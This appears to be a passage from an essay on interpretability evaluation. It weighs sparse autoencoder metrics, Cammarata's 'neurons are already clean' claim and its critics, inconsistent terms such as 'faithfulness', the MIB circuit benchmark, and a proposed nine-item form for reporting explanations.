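A real autoencoder produced almost the same pair of numbers as the second row. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but they put this figure in a footnote because they think the measure makes poor explanations look better than they are. In the main text, they reported that GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

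In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that the best autoencoders usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer. Tracing circuits through features requires several at once, which could reduce performance further. Leo Gao replied that scores based on zero ablation are misleadingly high. Neel Nanda agreed that the problem was real, but pointed out that it is hard to find the right curve relating compute to loss.

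The compute scale is more informative, but it doesn't measure the share of a model's mechanisms that an autoencoder captures either, because a model trained with a tenth of the compute is a different model rather than a tenth of the original. Bushnaq notes that an autoencoder might capture only half or a tenth of the features and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

A perfect score would not guarantee an explanation. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every possible state of the layer its own feature. It would rebuild the activations exactly but reveal no structure. Researchers can also improve the score by changing the model. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes adapting the language model to its autoencoder with a small amount of extra training. This lowers the loss, but the features then describe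 the adapted model, which may not be the one people wanted to understand.

### What Cammarata counted

Autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated subjects. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) weakened the case for autoencoders by showing that a language model's neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and that researchers can trace circuits through the neurons directly.

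Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. That example helped convince the field that networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron, but he now thinks that he and many others misread the evidence. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that around 90% of "neuron poles" have a single main job, though many of these also have minor jobs related to the main one. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

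Poles exist because the neurons in such models are more complicated than the simple kind that can't go below zero. Each one multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs x, after passing the first through a function that acts as a gate:

$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(w_g\cdot x)\,(w_u\cdot x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The activation a can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add its output to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. This is reasonable because the poles have opposite effects on later layers, but it raises the figure. A neuron that is positive on French text and negative on invoices counts as two clean poles, although someone counting whole neurons might call it one mixed neuron. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons.

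Cammarata says that the result depends on several other choices. The main one is how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. One neuron is most active on text about the Titanic, but its weak activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. Another is most active on text about Trump, and more weakly active on text about MAGA hats and people around him. A researcher could set the cut-off at a percentile of all activations or at a fraction of the strongest one, and the two rules can include quite different texts. Researchers also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing or two. In small samples that he examined more closely, considering only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying too heavily on any such score, and says he kept a number in the essay because early readers felt lost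 without one.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots from what it already detects. One neuron began with the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The finished neuron looks arbitrary to someone who doesn't know this history. However, a determined reader can find a link between almost any two subjects, so a useful null comparison would mix texts that activate two different neurons and check how often raters still see a single job with offshoots. Evidence from training is harder to dismiss, because an observer can watch the offshoots appear one after another. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held wherever he has looked.

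### Why the earlier figures were so low

Cammarata contrasts the 90% with two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The studies that reported 1.7% and 90%, three years apart, used different models and different rules for success, and the tools that describe neurons have improved a great deal, so the figures don't show that understanding rose by that much. Some of the earlier failures look like faults in the tools. For example, when an automatic method assigned unrelated functions to the Titanic neuron, the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. The method missed this because it considered only the preceding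 text. Someone could find out how much of the change is due to tools by rating the 2023 models again with current methods, or by rating Qwen3-32B by the 2023 rules.

Cammarata's experiments on image models separate the causes better. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. When he changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't force an image network to mix unrelated things in one neuron, but only indirect evidence about language models.

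### The companion paper

The essay was offered as a working hypothesis. On 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Cammarata is a co-author of the paper.

| Question | Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
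| Do weak activations matter? | Remove the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts | The intact model | Loss rose by 2.9% |
| How many roles does a neuron have? | Trace what drives it and what uses its output, then group similar cases | Random directions | Most had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others |
| Does a description predict when a neuron is active? | A language model reads the description and judges passages | Random text | 95% correct |
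| Can a description replace the neuron? | A language model simulates the activations, token by token | Ablating the neuron | Restored 73% of the damage that could be restored |

Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This test is demanding because the agents must produce something new instead of summarizing known examples. But passing it shows only that a description covers one thing that activates the neuron, not everything that does.

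Random text is a lenient comparison for the 95% figure. The description "boats" would pick out passages about the Titanic from random ones, even if the neuron didn't respond to any other ship. Passages about other ships would be a better test of how exact the description is. Gao and colleagues had noticed this problem in 2024 with a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an explanation that mentioned only "stop" still got a high score.

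The 73% also has a restricted denominator, since it covers only strong activations, one neuron at a time, and only the part of the damage that a simulation could in principle repair. Replacing all neurons at once with their descriptions would be a real test of coverage, and Bushnaq's point about several layers suggests that errors could accumulate.

How large the 2.9% rise is also depends on the scale used to measure it. For the invented model above, it would be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute. The equivalent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could be larger or smaller, so "a modest effect" is unclear without a unit. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions were most precise in those ranges. They also accept that some neurons combine several roles.

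### The same measurement on 23 models

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (28 November 2026), the group behind the forum account inneratom-ai extended the first of these tests to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group kept the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many (36 × 21.5/37.9).

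| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons involved helps show whether neurons are a sensible unit, and the trend is encouraging. But the work of checking what a model did depends on how many neurons there are to examine. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need almost 800 hours to go through the 286,000 neurons behind a single token, though AI agents could work much faster.

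Even the figure for Goodfire's own model depends on how researchers count. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, which is 7.8%. They left alone a further expert of 512 neurons that handles every token. With that expert included, the share is

$$\frac{320+512}{4096+512}=18\%$$

When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together and kept the strongest, the model needed 12%. All three percentages are correct, and each corresponds to the same rise in loss.

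The router may also make an expert's neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly legal text to one expert, every neuron there will seem to specialise in law. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. The group had not yet checked this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

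These measurements concern how many neurons a model needs, not whether each neuron has one job, so they don't test the 90% figure. The group plans a separate labelling study to test it.

### 90% and less than 0.01%

Cammarata's essay attracted attention well beyond the field. One admirer called it the most important AI paper of the year. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while the company discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire.

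*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, paraphrases three other researchers who were unimpressed by the essay. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

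The two percentages can both be right. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, about 1.6 million in total. Each can affect any neuron in a later layer through the residual stream, which makes about 1.3 trillion possible connections. Correctly describing every neuron and working out 100 million connections would cover all of the neurons but less than 0.01% of the connections. Most connections are presumably too weak to matter, so 1.3 trillion is more than anyone would need to explain, but nobody knows by how much. Hilton's figure was reported without a calculation, so it is safer to treat it as a judgement that very little is understood.

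Potts called the essay a hunch, a comment about its evidence, before the companion paper appeared. The paper addresses part of the question of evidence, though for a different Qwen model and with Goodfire's own tests. Independent raters could settle more of that question by applying a fixed rule for "one job" to a random sample of neurons in several models.

Another factual question is whether the descriptions hold on unusual text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron could have one clear function on ordinary web pages but behave quite differently on a jailbreak, which is the case safety researchers worry about.

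Neurons are also only part of a transformer. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that neurons do not store features in superposition but that the residual stream probably does, because it has much more need for compression. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons while the information passing between them is still in superposition. He says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

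Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in a Llama model that contributes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by what it adds to the model's output. By the second standard, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. No experiment can show which standard defines a job. Someone who wants to predict when the neuron will be active needs the first, and someone who wants to know what removing it would do needs the second.

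"Understand" is just as flexible. Cammarata's main claim is that researchers can study the network's own parts without training a second model to untangle them. Hilton's figure describes their progress so far. Knowing what 90% of the parts respond to would be a real advance for someone tracing a circuit, but they would still need to work out how those parts produce an answer. Nanda's muted reaction makes sense because his team at Google DeepMind had already turned from complete reverse engineering to practical problems, and interpretable neurons are useful to the team only if they help with those problems.

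testingthewaters suggests a simple standard for that kind of usefulness, which is whether an explanation tells people more than they would learn from reading the prompt. Finding the Titanic neuron active on a passage about the Titanic adds nothing. Finding a neuron for "this is a test" active on a request that never mentions testing would be worth knowing, even if the rest of the network were still a mystery.

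## What a shared vocabulary for evaluation would contain

Technical words cause more trouble than "understand", which most readers will notice is vague. Several communities have given the same technical word, such as "complete", exact but different definitions. Sundararajan and colleagues call attribution scores complete if they add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on the baseline. Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if it still behaves like the full model when the same attention heads are removed from both. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues define completeness as how much of a behaviour the identified parts account for. *The Attribution Impossibility* calls a ranking complete if it ranks every pair of inputs.

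An explanation can be complete in one of these senses and not in another. Integrated gradients scores for the Mary sentence would add up correctly by construction, even if they revealed nothing about how GPT-2 small tracks names. The Mary circuit reveals a good deal about that, but it did badly on the hardest version of its own completeness test. Someone who heard only that the scores were complete and the circuit wasn't would wrongly conclude that the scores are more informative about the network.

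Four other words have the same problem:

| Word | Meaning | Who uses it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A variable in the model's input, such as income | Lundberg and Lee |
| Feature | A direction in activation space | Olah and colleagues |
| Feature | Any subspace of a representation, whether or not it means anything to people | Joshi and colleagues |
| Feature | A part of the researcher's causal account that has a specific role | Lan and colleagues |
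| Faithfulness | How accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output | Jacovi and Goldberg |
| Faithfulness | How closely a circuit's output matches the full model's | Wang and colleagues |
| Faithfulness | How well importance scores match the measured effects of interventions | Barez and colleagues |
| Concept | Whatever distinguishes a user's examples from random ones | Kim and colleagues |
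| Concept | An item on a list that experts wrote | Koh and colleagues |
| Concept | An entry in the list that a sparse autoencoder learns | Lee and colleagues |
| Local | Close to one input | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Local | Limited to the inputs that someone tested | Joshi and colleagues |
| Local | In one place in the network, as in "localisation" | Hase and colleagues |

The same number can also have two names. Wang and colleagues report 87% for the Mary circuit as a measure of faithfulness. In the framework of Barez and colleagues, the same calculation gives a sufficiency score, which comes under "causal validity". A reader who looked up "faithfulness" in both works would be comparing different things.

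### Two numbers in place of "faithfulness"

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this for circuits in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. Their team, which included Wiegreffe, Bau and Belinkov, drew on several of the communities. People use "faithfulness" for two different goals. As the team noticed, some researchers want a circuit to contain the parts that help a model do a task, while others want it to contain every part that affects the task, including parts that get in the way.

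Their starting point is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit C recovers:

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here m is the lead of the right answer over the answer to a fixed comparison prompt, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. An attribution method produces a whole series of circuits, depending on how many connections someone decides to keep. Mueller and colleagues therefore calculate f for shares k of the network from 0.1% to 100%, and take two areas:

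$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

A higher circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best circuit-model distance (CMD) is zero. The difference matters for the Mary task because GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the right name. A circuit that omits these heads can outscore the full model, which raises its CPR but also moves it further from the model's behavior.

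In a contest based on the benchmark, one method had a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03 on the Mary task in GPT-2 small (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). The method must have selected different circuits for the two measures, because a single series of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 would have a CMD of at least 1.43, the distance from 2.43 to 1. A paper that reported only the method's "faithfulness" could mean either measure.

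The benchmark also fixes the tasks, which are Mary-type sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to a Llama model with eight billion weights. A hidden test set contains names that nobody can see while developing a method. In the original results, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to remove were best at finding circuits. In a second track, the task was to find where a model holds a variable of a proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled data, did best there, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than "neurons". That term is also ambiguous. Here it means any single activation, including those in the residual stream, so the result isn't specifically about the neurons Cammarata studied.

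Random circuits provide a null comparison. On the Mary task in GPT-2 small, they had a CMD of 0.75, which is what the formula gives for circuits that recover nothing at any size up to half the network and then improve steadily to a full match. The best methods got 0.02, but the formula gives little weight to small circuits, which are the only ones people can read. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything with 2% would get about 0.015, as good as the best entries.

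Results may not carry over between models either. One entry, which traces whole paths from input to output, got 0.02 on GPT-2 small but 0.57 on a Qwen model doing the same task. The organisers also included a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. In that model, attribution patching with average activations ranked real connections above others 78% of the time, compared with 71% for a version based on integrated gradients. On GPT-2 small the integrated gradients version did better, with a distance of 0.03 compared with 0.29. A small distance is at best indirect evidence that a method has found the connections a model uses.

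### What the proposals require

One broader proposal, *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Shichang Zhang and colleagues, 2025), points out that attributing outputs to inputs, to training data and to internal components is studied in largely separate literatures that use the same techniques: changing something, taking gradients, or fitting a linear approximation. Attribution patching, for example, reuses the saliency formula, but sharing a formula doesn't settle what each method's scores are evidence for.

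| Proposal | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | A common description of attribution methods | How good an explanation has to be |
| Mueller and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on fixed tasks, models and comparison prompts | Whether people can use the result |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025 | A valid causal explanation, then a comparison of its virtues | Whom the explanation is for |
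| Joshi and colleagues, 2026 | A precise target, a set of interventions, and the hypotheses they can't separate | Whether people can use the result |
| Lee and colleagues, May 2026 | Claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive | How to grade a claim |
| Lan and colleagues, June 2026 | Evidence for each item on a checklist | Whether the evidence is sound |
| Barez and colleagues, November 2026 | Measurements on five dimensions | How many rival explanations would score as well |

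Joshi and colleagues have the most exact vocabulary for the claim itself. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if someone could calculate it perfectly. The intervention class is the set of changes a researcher may make, and the equivalence class is the set of hypotheses the researcher can't tell apart using those changes. For the S-inhibition heads in the Mary circuit, the estimand might be the average change in Mary's lead when a researcher replaces the heads' output with their output on a sentence that has the names in the other order. The intervention class would be swaps between sentences of this type. Hypotheses that predict the same result for every such swap form one equivalence class, so more swaps of the same kind can't separate them.

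How much non-uniqueness matters depends on the use. Suppose one analysis finds a direction for speech and another for music, and a second analysis finds two mixtures of them. A linear monitor works equally well with either pair because it can take a weighted sum, but an engineer who wants to change only music needs the unmixed directions. Joshi and colleagues suggest that detection can tolerate any invertible linear mixing, steering needs the right group of directions, and editing a model's knowledge needs each direction separately. Setting the requirement by use seems better than always demanding the one true explanation.

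Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask which of two valid explanations to believe. They collect criteria from four traditions in the philosophy of science, including accuracy, simplicity, success on new data, and being hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. They define most of these mathematically, partly so that people can't use the same word for different things. Even so, simplicity has three versions, which can rank explanations differently. A description can be simpler than another when we count the features it mentions but more complex when we count bits. For example, naming one feature from a list of 16 million takes about 24 bits, while naming two from a list of 1,000 takes about 20.

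Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria also reveal a weakness in circuit research that benchmark scores don't show. Circuit researchers mostly explain one behaviour at a time, so their explanations rarely use the same parts to account for several behaviours or appeal to general laws. Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer compact proofs, a method that turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input would also establish its accuracy, but that takes a huge amount of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof of nearly the same accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to do this for large models.

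Lee and colleagues rate whole families of methods on three criteria, and no family passes all three. Concept bottleneck models pass on falsifiability and probing passes on reproducibility, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility and attention fails on all three. These ratings are hard to interpret because falsifiability applies to claims rather than families of methods. For example, Jain and Wallace stated a claim about attention in 2019 that was specific enough to test, and it failed.

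Lan and colleagues' checklist evaluates individual claims. To check a claim to have found a minimal circuit, a language model looks through the paper for evidence on ten points, such as necessity, null comparisons and results on new data. Their sample explanation of a Mary-type circuit passed eight, failing only on repeating the search from several starting points and on exploring ties when deciding which part to remove next. Such a tool can catch omissions quickly. But it checks only the written explanation, so a confidently written paper could pass even if it is mistaken.

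Barez and colleagues' framework is the broadest. Its five dimensions are attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability, each with formulas. Stability includes whether results hold under a new random seed or a paraphrase, and human interpretability includes whether people predict or repair the model better with the explanation than without it. The formulas still leave many choices open, such as which other behaviours to include when measuring specificity. Specificity is the effect of an intervention on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If the effect is 4 on the target and 1 on each of the others, specificity is 0.8 with one other behaviour in the set and 0.5 with four. One of the completeness measures counts the inputs on which ablating the identified parts has a meaningful effect. On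 the Mary task, GPT-2 small's first neuron layer would probably score well on this measure because the model depends heavily on that layer, though naming the layer explains almost nothing about how the model chooses between the two names.

### A form for stating an explanation

The nine items below combine ideas from these proposals and from the disputes over saliency maps, probes and circuits. No single proposal contains all nine. The form doesn't produce a grade, and "not tested" is an acceptable entry.

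1. **What is explained.** This should include the contrast, such as "Mary" rather than "John", since a different contrast can change the answer.
2. **Over which inputs, in which model.** One sentence, a template and ordinary web text support very different conclusions.
3. **In what units.** These might be words, neurons, heads, directions or human concepts.
4. **What kind of causal claim.** The entry could be that information is decodable, that changing it changes the output, or that it acts through a particular route. An attribution score may instead be only a division of the output by a stated rule.
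5. **What measure, and what score.** This includes what the researcher substituted for the original activations.
6. **Against which null comparison.** The entry should give its score too.
7. **Which rivals remain.** These are the other explanations that would have passed the same tests.
8. **What coverage.** A percentage needs its denominator.
9. **For whom.** An explanation for a loan applicant and one for an engineer can both be good and have little in common.

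An imaginary case from Lan and colleagues shows why the measure needs its own entry. Researchers say they have found the components a medical model uses to flag possible heart attacks, but they have measured only the probability of the label "urgent". If restoring a component raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and that of "not urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6, the researchers' score improves by half, but the model still favours "not urgent" two to one. In the imaginary audit, several components that had seemed important turn out to have little effect, or the wrong effect, on the choice between the labels.

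The right null comparison depends on the causal claim, and Eftekharizadeh specifies one for each of three kinds of evidence. If a few components carry most of an effect, they should be compared with components of the same kind, in the same layers, that matter as much in general. If activations from another run change the output, they should be compared with activations from a run in which the variable had a different value. If a direction decodes the variable, it should be compared with a direction fitted to shuffled labels. The form should also record the sizes of the edits. In one of Eftekharizadeh's models, an intervention passed its control on one measure, but the real and control edits had different sizes, so the pass is hard to interpret.

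### The four answers to "why Mary?"

Only the circuit column below describes a finished experiment. The others are designs for experiments, so they have no scores.

| | Input attribution | Probe | Concept direction | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is explained | Why "Mary" leads "John" by more here than in a comparison sentence | Whether a layer contains the repeated name | How a concept affects Mary's lead | How GPT-2 small produces the lead |
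| Inputs | This sentence and the comparison | Sentences of this type, with new names in the test | Sentences of this type, and the examples that define the concept | Sentences of this type |
| Units | Words | One layer's activations | "The person who receives something" | Attention heads |
| Causal claim | None beyond a rule for dividing the difference | None | Moving along the direction changes the lead | These heads produce the lead by a particular route |
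| Measure and score | Match with the effect of replacing each word | Accuracy on new sentences | Share of sentences in which the lead grows | 87% of the lead remains with the other heads mean-ablated |
| Null comparison | The same method on a randomised model | An untrained network, and random labels | Directions from random sets of examples | Random circuits of the same size |
| Rivals | Other rules and other comparison sentences | Anything that always accompanies the repeated name | "The name that occurs once" | A smaller circuit with a closer match |
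| Coverage | All of the difference, by construction | None of the output | One influence on the lead | The choice between two names, without the neuron layers |
| For whom | Someone who can change the prompt | A researcher deciding where to look | Someone who thinks in terms of giving and receiving | A researcher predicting the model's mistakes |

Comparing the entries side by side resolves several apparent conflicts. The attribution's 100% and the circuit's 87% are shares of different things. A probe might find the repeated name in a layer that has no heads in the circuit, but that doesn't count against the circuit, because the probe's entry doesn't cover whether the model uses that information. The attribution may give the second "John" a high positive score for "Mary". This agrees with the circuit, in which the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" when they steer the model away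 from that name.

Two attribution methods that give "store" different scores don't conflict either, unless people use both to predict what would happen without the word.

The concept and circuit columns still conflict. In every sentence of this type, the person who receives something is also the person whose name occurs once. A direction found from such sentences could represent either, and the person who chose the examples would naturally name it "receiver". To separate the two, a researcher could end the sentence with "John got a drink from". The right answer is still "Mary", whose name still occurs once, but she is now the giver. If the direction represents receiving, moving along it should make "Mary" a more likely answer in the original sentence but not in the new one. If it represents a name that occurs once, moving along it should make "Mary" more likely in both.

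The results for prompts that repeat both names favour the repetition-based account but don't fully support it, so each column should list the other column's account as a partial rival.

The conflict between the two Mary circuits is partly real. Both can be right if the claim is only that each set of heads is enough to produce the lead. If the claim is that a set contains every head that matters, the smaller circuit is wrong because it leaves out the negative and backup heads, and the larger one might be wrong too. Lan and colleagues mention a forum comment by a researcher who tested the Mary circuit with causal scrubbing and recovered only a fraction of the original lead. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, but an entry that listed 87% without the method would hide the discrepancy.

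### Would a standard come too soon?

Many researchers would object that the field is too young for a shared standard. Its methods change every year or two, and a standard written now could make it hard to publish new kinds of explanation. Recent history gives the objection some support. If journals had required the reconstruction score that Google DeepMind's team pursued in 2024, many more people would have worked on improving it without knowing what the improvement was good for. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge a similar danger: if researchers all study the same tasks, they may get better only at those tasks. They included multiple-choice and science questions because hardly anyone had studied them.

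Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision by anyone with evidence, and never a definitive test of whether a study is right. They also think that general techniques such as activation patching will outlast particular tools, so advice about the techniques won't go out of date quickly. One precedent they cite is a 2001 biology standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. It specifies what researchers must report so that others can interpret and repeat the experiment.

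That precedent supports a form more than a score. A required score gives people a reason to raise it, so any flaw in the formula, such as MIB's low weight on small circuits, affects what they work on. A requirement to state the inputs, the null comparison and the remaining rivals disadvantages only methods whose users don't want to disclose them. The form also takes much less work. Barez and colleagues warn that measuring all five of their dimensions could take too many resources for large studies, whereas a researcher can fill in the form's nine entries in an afternoon, even if some of them are "not tested".

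The form could still leave out things that later turn out to matter, and it already fits some explanations badly. Saphra looks for the answer to "why Mary?" in training. She would have to report when in training the name mover heads appeared and which data produced them, and the form has no entry for either. The null comparison would also have to change, since her explanation starts from an untrained network. It might be a second training run without the relevant data, which would take far more compute than anything in the table.
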